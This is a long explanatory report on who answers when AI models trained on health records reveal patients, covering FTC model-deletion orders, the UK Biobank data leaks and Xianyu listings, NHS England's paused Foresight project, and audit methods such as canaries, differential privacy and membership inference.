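The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without showing that any particular person was identified. A company may be deceiving people if it describes data as anonymous when the data can still be linked to them. The FTC generally has no authority over nonprofits, so it could pursue the invented company but probably not a nonprofit hospital group.

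In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose app stored users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used photos from the app to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The order required it to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Lawyers call the forced deletion of models and algorithms built with improperly used data algorithmic disgorgement.

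The 2024 case against the antivirus company Avast involved something closer to a false claim of anonymity. Avast had promised to share users' browsing data only in anonymous and aggregate form. The FTC alleged that Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot had sold detailed records to more than 100 companies. According to the FTC, each device had a unique identifier that let buyers follow a person over time and, in some cases, match the records with their own data. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, to stop selling browsing data for advertising, and to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it.

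By the same logic, the FTC could order the invented company to delete its model if the company had publicly called its training data anonymized and the model reproduced recognizable notes. However, Everalbum and Avast misled their own users, whereas the patients never dealt with the company and may never have read its claims. The FTC might instead have to argue that releasing an untested model was unfair because it caused substantial harm that patients could not avoid.

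It is unclear whether the FTC would bring such a case. In January 2025 it finalized an order requiring the location data seller Gravy Analytics to delete historic data and products made from it. That December, however, it withdrew a 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr, citing the government's policy of removing obstacles to AI development. The Rytr case concerned fake reviews, not privacy, so it is weak evidence of whether the FTC would still order a company to delete a model trained on mislabeled data.

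A deletion order binds the company it names, not everyone who has a copy of the model, though some orders require the company to contact others. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, to delete the images and the models made from them and to direct third parties to do the same. Third parties that ignore such a request do not violate the order, because they are not parties to it.

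If the invented company offers its model only through its own web page, deleting the model ends public access. If hospitals have licensed copies, the company can identify them and ask for the copies back, and it could enforce that request if the license provides for it. If the company has published open weights, it could ask the websites that host the model to remove it, but copies already downloaded would remain, as they would under a European erasure order. To get those copies deleted, the FTC would need a separate case against each holder, based on that holder's own deceptive or unfair conduct.

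## How was responsibility handled in two UK cases, UK Biobank and Foresight?

No British court or regulator is known to have decided who is responsible when a trained model identifies a patient. Two recent cases are similar enough to show how custodians, ministers and regulators respond when people stop trusting de-identified records. In the first, researchers accidentally put UK Biobank volunteers' records on a public website, and other people later offered such records for sale. In the second, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, kept the records and an AI model called Foresight inside a secure data environment, but family doctors still objected and the project stopped.

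### Records on a code-sharing website

UK Biobank, a charity, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave biological samples and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. From 2012, approved researchers could download de-identified copies of the data. Their institutions first had to sign a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that required them to keep the data secure, not pass it on, and delete it when the project ended. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received downloads, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), written by a committee that the charity's board set up.

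Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish the computer code behind a paper, and many researchers put it on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. Some uploaded UK Biobank participants' records along with the code. In a letter to participants, Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, says the charity first found such a file in 2022 and had it removed. Later measures included compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and a daily automated search (Collins, 2026). The problem continued, and Rocher and Morley, writing in the medical journal *BMJ*, count at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

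Under the contract, each institution was responsible for its researchers' uploads. But Biobank had chosen to distribute thousands of copies of its data, which made a few careless uploads likely. The committee accepts this reasoning, since its remedy is to prevent accidental uploads by leaving researchers with as few copies as possible.

A takedown notice removes the file from the website but not the copies people have already made. AI companies also train models on public web pages and code, so Biobank's AI policy treats posting records on GitHub as a way of giving them to a public model and forbids it, even by accident. Nobody has shown that a model learned Biobank records this way. If one did, its developer would have no agreement with Biobank.

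### One volunteer and two facts

On March 14, 2026, the *Guardian* reported on the exposed files and tested whether it could find a volunteer's record in them using some health details she had provided. According to Rocher and Morley, two easily known facts were enough to find her.

Collins told participants that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He said she intended to stay in the study, and he advised participants not to reveal specific details about themselves on social media or websites.

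The newspaper did her no wrong because she cooperated, but the search would have been just as easy without her cooperation. A colleague or former partner who knew the same two facts could have found her record without asking her and read the rest of it. The advice about social media has a similar weakness, because people can learn about an operation or a long illness in many other ways, even if a volunteer never posts anything.

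Collins's claim that a searcher needs matching information from another source is better supported. Biobank's committee also reports that it knows of no participant in 14 years who was identified without their cooperation. However, a person who recognizes a neighbor in a downloaded file has little reason to tell Biobank. The committee complains of a lack of "hard evidence" on re-identification risk and wants outside researchers to study it, taking into account the newest AI models, rare diseases and what participants post online.

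Rocher and Morley accuse Biobank of playing down the exposure by relying on the word "de-identified". They point out that legal protection in the UK does not depend on that word, and that the ICO treats data as personal if someone could re-identify people with public sources and ordinary investigative techniques. The committee's own report has the same problem. Its opening letter assures participants that researchers receive no indirectly identifying information, such as rare occupations or free text. But according to an annex, researchers can request a participant's location to the nearest square kilometer, and genetic sequences are inherently unique to a person.

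Rocher and Morley also worry that volunteers will stop sharing data. Care.data, a plan to collect GP (family doctor) patient records from across England in one database, collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out. In 2021, opt-outs almost doubled in one month over a similar plan. Rocher and Morley want research bodies to treat privacy incidents as hospitals treat threats to patient safety, by telling people what happened and investigating to learn from it.

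They did approve of one change Biobank made in 2024, when it ended most downloads and required researchers to analyze the data on its own online platform. A month after the *Guardian*'s article, Biobank learned that people had been taking records out of that platform.

### For sale on Xianyu

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download. Three offered records of individual participants, and one of these described data on all 500,000, including coded diagnoses.

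Biobank's analysts traced the listings to Chinese hospitals by comparing the sellers' screenshots and samples with the data Biobank had given to each project. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot showed participant codes that Biobank had issued to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The project's leader contacted the seller, and Biobank then analyzed the dataset on offer, which came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Biobank later received a second anonymous tip, about a Chinese training company called MUMDATA, and linked a screenshot in the company's materials to a project at Soochow University.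 Biobank could not tie the sample data it received to any project.

Alibaba removed the listings with the help of the British and Chinese governments, and Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But sellers did give data to people who were investigating them. Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one seller, and the project leader in Beijing apparently obtained a dataset from another. medConfidential (2026), a British group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, claims that all of Biobank's data has leaked, at about the price of a pint of beer, and that the committee's report leaves this out. The published evidence doesn't show that all of the data leaked, because the material that Biobank's analysts traced to these listings contained only parts of it.

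The platform stopped researchers from downloading Biobank's own files but let them export files they had made, since they need their results for publication. No software or person checked whether a results file contained participants' records. Biobank believes the people involved altered the data and then exported it this way.

Biobank knew that it could not yet check what data researchers exported from its platform. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that researchers would not get GP records through the platform until it could. In April 2025, medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter in which some of Biobank's users warned that a malicious user could "trivially" export data. Biobank was buying an automated checking system, and had estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. So it held back the GP records but left the rest of the volunteers'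 data without the same protection. That may have looked reasonable when the alternative was to stop thousands of projects, but only Biobank could make the choice, and the hospitals had no say in how the platform worked.

### Who answered for the listings

The penalties fell mostly on the hospitals. The committee found that all three listings involved serious breaches of the Material Transfer Agreement. Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals, though it may reconsider the last two bans when its investigation ends. The committee mentions no ban on the Shanghai hospital whose project had received the dataset in the second listing. It admits that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals reported, which Biobank had little opportunity to verify.

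A ban punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, but Biobank has few other ways to act because its contract is with the institution. The postgraduate and the temporary employee had never registered with Biobank, so it depended on their hospitals to deal with them.

Biobank apologized to its participants, and the committee conceded that it "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data. The committee also found that executives had told the board too late and taken too long to write to participants, some of whom learned about the listings from the news. Biobank accepted all nine recommendations, including a security team, audits of whether researchers have deleted old downloads, and checks on everything that leaves the platform.

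These findings come from an internal review. Three of the review committee's five members were Biobank trustees, and the other two already sat on one of Biobank's governance committees, although an independent risk expert advised the review committee. Its secretary was Biobank's general counsel, who is also Biobank's data protection officer and was one of the executives the committee interviewed. The report is candid in places, but it can't settle whether Biobank broke the law.

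The ICO could settle that. Biobank notified the regulator on April 17 and later answered its questions. On April 29 the ICO's criminal investigators began separately investigating whether a third party had committed an offense under section 170 of the Data Protection Act by taking or disclosing the data. That investigation makes sense only if Biobank's coded records still count as personal data. The re-identification offense fits the sellers less well, because they are not known to have identified anyone. No ICO decision about Biobank or the sellers is publicly known. The people who exported the data appear to be in China.

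The government and the suppliers of health records had more immediate power. Biobank closed its platform on April 23 at the government's request and told 28,582 researchers that their work there had stopped. Some of them faced missing thesis deadlines, though they had broken no rule. On the same day, a minister told Parliament that new guidance on controlling research data would follow soon (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 23rd April 2026*, 2026).

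Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, set out a gradual reopening from September. At first, researchers would not be able to download results. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and automated checks would follow by early 2027. Only institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and deletions would regain access. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that the bodies supplying health records must be satisfied with the platform's security. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that an outside security firm had cleared the platform by October 22, but the government and the health data controllers had not yet given approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a December 16 user meeting, refers to a staged reopening.

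### Copies that no contract reaches

Closing the platform did not affect the data that researchers had already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions could download records before the 2024 change, and some 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Their contracts have expired, but they must still delete the data. About 1,200 other projects could keep downloaded data until their contracts end, the last by April 2027.

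Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the listings to argue that a custodian should keep overseeing data after it has approved access. They want to combine technical measures such as audit logs with institutional responsibility for what happens to the data later. Biobank's case supports their argument, because Biobank had the right to audit deletion and a list of the institutions that had not confirmed deletion, but planned a systematic audit only after the listings appeared.

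Better oversight would still not cover a stranger who copied a file from GitHub or bought one from a seller. That person never agreed to Biobank's Material Transfer Agreement, so Biobank could not sue them under it if they trained a model on the file and published it. UK data protection law might apply to them, but Biobank or the ICO would first have to find them, possibly abroad. The volunteers can do even less. They can withdraw, which stops Biobank's researchers from using their data in future but doesn't erase a copy on a stranger's computer. By May 22, 276 volunteers had asked to withdraw and Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals.

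### Foresight

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at King's College London and University College London were training it on de-identified records of 57 million people in England, including hospital admissions and COVID-19 vaccinations from November 2018 to the end of 2023. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced the project that May. The project was limited to COVID-related research, and both the model and the data were to stay in NHS England's secure data environment.

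NHS England paused Foresight within a month, after the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked it to stop and to refer itself to the ICO. The committee objected that nobody had told it the researchers were training an AI model on GP records gathered for work on COVID-19. The pause was to last while NHS England's data protection officer reviewed the project, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). In its defense, NHS England said that it had a data sharing agreement with the research consortium, that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement, and that staff checked all results before they left the environment.

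The doctors objected to the purpose the data was used for, and nobody had reported a leak. A secure environment can stop a researcher from taking records away, but the custodian has to decide whether training a model to predict heart attacks and other illnesses counts as COVID research. If it doesn't, the custodian should have refused the training, however well it guarded the data.

As far as is publicly known, NHS England has not restarted Foresight and the ICO has not published a decision on it. Most public information about later events comes from medConfidential, which opposes the project. In July 2025 it complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show how it had met its obligations when it allowed the processing. medConfidential (2025) points to a single line in a 2020 public register of data uses, which was written about three years before the project began and did not describe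 it.

The researchers published a preprint in 2026. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by medConfidential, claims that the preprint contains no results because the team had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. It also claims that the project has not been submitted for approval since and that the investigation report seems not to be public, and it asks what the team's 2025 publicity was based on. Without published results, outsiders cannot check how well the model worked or whether it memorized anyone's data, though the team could have tested it inside the environment.

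medConfidential says the regulator, the ICO, agrees that the records are personal data. This is plausible for coded records, but the ICO is not known to have said so publicly about Foresight.

Responsibility for the approval is also in dispute. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which brought the consortium together, is based at Health Data Research UK, a research institute. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* alleges that the institute told the ICO it had made no decisions about access, and that the preprint contradicts this. If the institute took part in those decisions, it could be a controller. If it only gave support, the doctors' complaint is mainly a matter for NHS England and whoever else set the project's purpose.

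The risk that Foresight would reveal a patient was probably low. Richard Dobson, who co-led the research, called its data "broad but shallow", and models trained on similar coded records have shown little memorization of individuals. But he also hoped to add clinicians' notes, and models trained on notes have leaked far more. An approval based on coded records should not extend to notes without new tests.

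### When may a trained model leave?

Foresight's team did not have to decide whether the model was safe to release, because it was meant to stay inside its secure environment. Other researchers who train models in secure environments want to publish them or use them elsewhere, and British custodians' rules on this differ. UK LLC, which runs a secure data environment for long-running population studies, has the strictest rules.

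| Custodian | Can a trained model leave? | Who judges the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Yes, unless it could reproduce or imitate participants' records | The researcher who trained it |
| UK LLC | No | Nobody, since the ban has no exceptions |
| NHS England, for Foresight | The model was to stay inside | NHS staff, for results that leave |

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires researchers who want to share a model to first determine whether it could output participants' records, generate equivalent records, actual or synthetic, or otherwise substitute for the data. If it could, sharing the model counts as giving direct access to the records, which the Material Transfer Agreement forbids. The invented company's note generator would fail this test even if it had memorized nothing, because it is designed to write realistic patient records.

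The rule is strict, but the person applying it usually wants to publish. The policy doesn't require a particular test, limit how much a model may reveal, or mention membership inference, which identified some patients with near certainty in Knolle and colleagues' study of diagnostic models. A researcher could honestly conclude that a diagnostic model cannot produce anyone's record, and release one that can still be used to find out who took part in a study.

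Biobank's committee is more worried than the policy suggests. It sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and it wants an urgent review. If the committee is right, some researchers may already have unknowingly shared models that fail Biobank's condition. The planned output checks may also miss these models, because they search files for participants' records, and a record memorized in a model's parameters doesn't look like a row of data. Someone would have to attack the model to find it.

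UK LLC avoids this problem by forbidding researchers from taking any AI model out of its environment or bringing in one that is already trained. The policy dates from May 2026 and is under review. Keeping models inside prevents records from leaving in them, but it also prevents hospitals from using the models and other scientists from testing them on their own patients.

medConfidential argues that the NHS would lose little by keeping models inside. Researchers could test a model there and publish only what they learned, as the RECOVERY trial did when it found that the drug dexamethasone helped some COVID-19 patients. This works for a finding that a doctor can read and apply. It works less well for Foresight, which would have to process an individual patient's history to predict what might happen to her. Either the hospital would have to send her record into the secure environment, or the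 model would have to leave it. In the second case, someone would have to test how much the model reveals about the 57 million people whose records trained it, and take responsibility for the answer.

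## Can an audit show that a model leaks, and whose failure it was?

A custodian deciding whether a model may leave a secure data environment needs an estimate of how much it could reveal about any patient in the training data. After a leak, a patient or regulator needs to know how one person's details got out and which organization could have prevented it. People call both assessments audits, but they rely on different evidence, and an auditor can do the second properly only if the organizations kept the right records from the start.

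### Testing the records before training

The easiest check is to count the unique records in the file, then use the formula of Rocher and colleagues to estimate how many of those patients would also be unique in the whole region. The count misses anything the doctor wrote in free text, because it only works on data in columns.

A record can stand out without having a name attached. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* gives an example table of six COVID-19 patients by age band and hospital area, and only one is in their twenties. If the table came from the first week of admissions in South London, when young patients were rare, a news report might reveal that patient's name.

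The ICO requires organizations to use the motivated intruder test to judge whether an outsider could take that last step. The test imagines a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and is willing to make inquiries. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner, and the list of sources they are likely to use now includes AI chatbots. For confidential files, the organization should also consider intruders with specialist skills. A lucky guess does not count as identification, since the intruder must have some certainty about whose record it is.

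An organization can run the test itself, hire outsiders or do both. The ICO suggests outside experts for complex data because they may know of sources and techniques that staff have overlooked. The invented hospital group could draw 500 patients at random, add 100 with rare illnesses and ask testers to name them from the stripped summaries. Only the group could check the answers, because it holds the key to the codes. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars a search, so running an AI agent over all 600 summaries would cost $600 to $2,400 at that rate. The group would need to run the agent under its own control, since pasting summaries into a public chatbot would disclose them. In the UK, testers who work with the group's consent would not commit the re-identification offense.

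Testers who know nothing about the patient would not reproduce the invented leak, because the man already knew his colleague's illness, her town and the season of her treatment. A second round should give testers the facts a coworker would have and ask them to find the record. The ICO describes a similar risk, in which an employee realizes that an absence statistic refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. It tells organizations to consider such personal knowledge when they have a reasonable basis for it, not merely because they can imagine it. A rare illness in a small town seems a reasonable basis.

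The ICO expects organisations to reassess anonymized data when new attacks appear, before new recipients get access and when the purpose changes. A hospital group that cleared its file for in-house statistics would have to reassess it before giving it to a company that trains public models. A recipient that finds it can identify people in data described as anonymous must treat the data as personal and tell the sender.

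### Planting canaries in the training data

Testing the training data cannot show what a model will retain from it. To measure retention, an auditor can add canaries to the data, which are random markers that no general pattern predicts. Stibbe and colleagues used labels with only two possible values, so a model that had learned nothing would still get about half of them right by chance. Longer markers are harder to guess, so reproducing one is stronger proof that the model memorized it.

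Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities, to each article. After training, the auditor measures the model's loss on the planted number and on the alternatives, or a random sample of them, and ranks the planted number by how low its loss is. If the model never trained on the article, the planted number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so its chance of being among the k numbers with the lowest loss is at most k divided by a billion.

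The exposure score expresses this rank in bits:

exposure = log2(number of possible canaries) − log2(rank of the planted canary)

A planted number ranked in the middle of the billion has an exposure of 1, and a number ranked first has an exposure of about 30. An exposure of 10 or more would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries.

The hospital group could add 200 invented summaries with random codes to its file, including some once and others eight times to imitate pasted histories. If the finished model gave the codes unusually high probabilities, the group could prove that the company had trained on its file and see how much repetition increased the risk. The group would have to show that it drew the codes at random and did not choose them after seeing the model, which it could do by depositing the list with an outsider before sending the file. It would also need the model's probabilities,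 which the company could refuse to provide unless the contract required it or the weights were public.

An auditor can't infer from a random number's high exposure how well the model remembers a sentence about a patient's fall. A developer may also delete strange codes when cleaning the data. Stibbe and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model with canaries, so their finding of weak retention applies directly only to that copy, although the two versions performed almost equally well.

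UK Biobank lets the researcher who trained a model decide whether its audit results are good enough, which creates a conflict of interest. The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC), which runs a secure data environment, avoids this by testing models itself. According to HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, its staff attack a model before release, ask researchers to describe the training data and how they prepared it, and may refuse to release the model.

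### What differential privacy promises

Canaries measure retention after it has happened. Differential privacy limits it in advance. A training method M satisfies the guarantee with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Let D be the hospital file with one woman's summary in it, D′ the same file without it, and S the set of all models that would reproduce her summary. Under the formula, the probability of getting a model in S when training on D is at most e^ε times the probability when training on D′, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, including her summary makes no difference to that probability. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which excludes very little.

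Developers usually get the guarantee by choosing training examples at random, limiting how much each one can change the parameters and adding random noise to every adjustment. *UniAud* (2025) points out that a mistake in any of these steps can make the real risk higher than the stated one. Noise tends to make a model less accurate, so developers have a reason to accept a larger ε.

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If each summary counts separately, a guarantee of ε = 1 per summary gives a woman with eight summaries a limit of ε = 8 for all of them together. A hospital should therefore ask for a guarantee per patient.

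### Turning an attack into a number

The formula also lets an auditor test the promise. Let S be the event that a membership inference attack flags a certain record as part of the training data. The attack's true positive rate is the probability of that event when the record was in the data, and its false positive rate is the probability when it was not. The formula then gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

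and therefore

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose an attack flags 10 percent of the records that were in the training data and 1 percent of those that were not, and δ is zero. Then ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3. A developer who promised ε = 1 has broken the promise, because an attack with 1 percent false positives could then flag at most 2.7 percent of the records in the data. A developer who promised ε = 8 may have kept it, and the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 8. The training mathematics gives an upper limit on the risk, and the audit gives a lower limit. A weak attack gives a lower limit near zero, which a stronger attack may later raise.

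The rates at which an audit flags training records and other records are estimates. If the auditor tests 100 of each and flags 10 training records and 1 other record, both true rates could be around 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the result doesn't establish a leak. If the auditor tests 10,000 of each and flags 1,000 and 100, the lower limit on epsilon, the measure of privacy loss, is about 2.

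Early audits estimated these rates by training a model many times, with and without a record, which takes too much computation for a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can skip those in between. With δ at 0 and ε at 1, at most about 73 percent of the guesses should be right, apart from luck. If 900 out of 1,000 are right, ε is at least about 2.

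*Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses each canary's loss as its score because stronger attacks need extra models, which a single-run audit is meant to avoid. But *UniAud* notes that single-run audits detect less than audits that train the model repeatedly, especially as the number of audit examples grows, so a single-run audit that finds little leakage is weaker evidence that the model doesn't leak.

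The invented company planted no canaries and has already released its model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes auditing such a model by comparing records known to be in the training data with records known to be outside it. The paper likens older audits to randomized trials and its own to an observational study, so its method has to correct for other differences between the groups, such as a change in how doctors write notes.

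*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps buyers interpret these promises. It explains that a lack of standards makes claims hard to compare, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. Differential privacy does not support that promise, because it limits what one record adds to the result, and a colleague could still identify a patient from other sources. A hospital offered a "differentially private" model should at least ask what ε and δ are, what counts as one record, and who checked the software.

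### Why a membership test is weak proof after a leak

Suppose the woman in the invented case wants to prove that the company trained on her record, and an expert runs the same attack, which has a 10 percent true positive rate and a 1 percent false positive rate. The hospital file covers 200,000 people in a region of 10 million. If the expert tested everyone in the region, the attack would flag 20,000 people who are in the file and 98,000 who are not, so about 17 percent of the flags would be correct. If the attack flags the woman, her chance of being in the file rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent, but the result is still far more likely to be wrong than right.

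The answer depends on what else the expert knows. If the patient can show that she was one of the 250,000 people the hospital treated in the relevant period, the chance that she is in the file is already 80 percent before the test, and a positive result raises it to almost 98 percent. Most of the proof then comes from her hospital bill rather than the test. A negative result would hardly help the company, because the attack misses nine out of ten people who are in the file.

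Published attacks often perform worse than their headline scores when members are rare. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated earlier results assuming that one record in ten is a member. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and data set kept a precision of at least 95 percent. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, but adds that even an uncertain positive can give an attacker someone to investigate.

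Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how much a near-perfect comparison model would help in detecting training documents. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model for which the Allen Institute for AI had published the training data and enough detail to reconstruct the order in which it was used. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from the swaps, served as the comparison. Even with this comparison, which no real attacker would have, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of the documents that had appeared once, at 1 percent false positives. Repetition made detection much easier. Among scientific papers, the test caught about 6 percent of those inserted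 once and 79 percent of those inserted eight times, although there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels of repetition.

Proving that a company trained on a whole file is easier than proving that it trained on one record. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. The hospital group might prove that the company used its summaries even if no patient could prove that hers was among them. It would need comparison summaries of the same kind that the company never had. In the study, training on some papers also made similar papers left out of the training data more predictable to the model, and this shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of being inserted into the data.

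Near-copies cause worse errors. Liu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on news articles and calibrated a test to wrongly flag 1 percent of articles absent from the training data (*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, 2026). When the training data held a near-copy of an absent article, the test flagged the absent article 99.7 percent of the time. Hospital notes contain many near-copies because doctors reuse templates, so a positive result for one patient may come from another patient's note. If the near-copy is an earlier summary of the same patient, the error matters less to her, since her history was in the data anyway. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how a company could exploit such errors in court, by running the investigator's test on similar records it never used and showing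 the judge the false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues make the more basic objection that an expert can't know how often a test falsely accuses a developer without knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the record. An outsider doesn't have the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model. Texts newer than the model are a poor substitute for records it didn't train on, because they differ in subject and style. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) also considers a developer who has paraphrased the data, and finds that the tests respond mainly to wording and to differences between kinds of text.

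These objections are convincing when the auditor is an outsider, but much weaker once a regulator or court obtains the training data. An auditor who has the data has little need for a membership test, because she can look the record up. The tests are still useful before release as a warning about the most exposed people, since Knolle and colleagues identified some patients in training data with near certainty.

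### Comparing the output with the training data

With a preserved copy of the exact text the model trained on, an auditor can make the comparison that Tonekaboni and colleagues call for and search for the leaked note. She looks for the longest stretch of text that the model's output shares with any record. To see how long a chance match can be, she also compares the output with notes written after the company received the file. If those newer notes never share more than 20 tokens with the output and the woman's summary shares 70, coincidence is a poor explanation.

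The search works only if the auditor has the corpus the model was trained on. The hospital's original file does not quite match it, because the developer cleans, splits and reorders records before training. When training starts, the developer can compute a fingerprint of the final corpus, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposit it with a third party. Without a fingerprint, the company could remove the woman's summaries before handing over the corpus, and the auditor might never know.

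### An order of inquiry for the hospital case

A match shows that the model leaked, but not who could have prevented the leak. The questions in the table help to establish who could have, starting with the one that can end the inquiry early.

| Question | Party that an unfavorable answer points to | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output match the training corpus? | The developer, or the maker of the base model if the match is only in that model's data | Fingerprinted corpus, saved output, comparison with newer notes |
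| Did identifiers stay in the record? | Whoever removed them, and the developer if a simple search would have found them | Original summary, file as sent, log of the removal software |
| Was the record unique? | The custodian, which chose the level of detail | Dated uniqueness count, intruder test report or expert's analysis |
| Did the record repeat, or did training pass over it too often? | The developer, and the custodian if it knew about pasted histories and kept quiet | Search for near-copies, training log, saved versions of the model |
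| Did anyone ignore warnings or query limits? | The developer for failed leak tests, the deployer for complaints and suspicious use | Test reports, internal messages, query logs |
| What outside information did identification need? | The person who searched, if deliberately; the custodian, if the information was public when it shared the file | The prompt, dated copies of public posts |

Suppose the auditor examines the invented case and finds a 70-token match. The summary contains no name, address or patient number, so the data office did that part of its job. The woman's record is unique, and the expert who approved the file considered only what the company's employees could do with it. Her psychiatric history appears in four summaries because doctors pasted it from one into the next. According to the company's training log, the model made five passes over the file, so it trained on the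 passage 20 times. Before release, the company tested only general questions and did not answer an engineer's request to try prompts that resemble real notes. The query log contains one ordinary request from the man, which no query limit would have stopped. The woman wrote about her illness online a year after the hospital group shared the file.

On these findings, the company has the most to explain. It could have found the near-copies, trained for fewer passes and tested the model with the kind of prompt its customers would use. The man did what the page invited him to do. The hospital group left in a combination of details that singled her out, and nobody had asked its expert about a public model. The expert could not have found her post, because it was new, but he could have expected some colleague to know about her illness.

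The company might answer that the hospital pasted in the repeated histories and that the model would not have leaked the note without them. An auditor can test this by having the company remove three of the woman's four summaries and retrain with the same settings, starting from the version of the model it had before the hospital file. If the note no longer appears, the repetition was decisive. If it still appears, the company cannot blame the pasted histories. Training has random elements, so the auditor should repeat the experiment several times. This is practical for a 0.6-gigabyte fine-tuning file, but hardly ever for the data behind a large base model. Removing all four summaries would show whether the model had guessed the psychiatric stay from general patterns.

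### Who can demand the records?

Such an inquiry needs the corpus, the training logs, the query logs and the model's weights. The logs must be detailed. Banaei and colleagues could rebuild a training stage only because the institute had published the starting model, the settings and the number that fixed the order of the data. In the invented case, the company has all of these. If it had published the weights, anyone could test the model, but nobody would have a log of what users asked.

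A European regulator can order an organization to provide information and access to personal data and equipment, and the UK's regulator has similar powers. In the United States, HHS can demand the expert's analysis from the hospital group but nothing from the company, while the FTC can demand documents from the company if it suspects deception. A court can order disclosure if the lawsuit isn't dismissed first. The hospital group can see only what its contract allows, so it needs an audit clause in the contract before it sends the file.

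The EDPB lists what regulators should ideally find in a developer's documents when it claims that a model is anonymous:

- any assessment of the risks to people, or the reasons for not making one
- the advice of the data protection officer, if there was one
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, for each source of data, and the attackers the developer had in mind
- the measures taken, or checks made, at every later stage of the model's life
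- evidence of resistance to attack, including the ratio of data to parameters, who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- what the developer told deployers and patients about the remaining risks

This list is good for judging whether a developer was careful but less useful for tracing a leak, because it covers documents about the training data and omits the data itself and the users' queries. Passing many tests also doesn't disprove a leak that someone has demonstrated.

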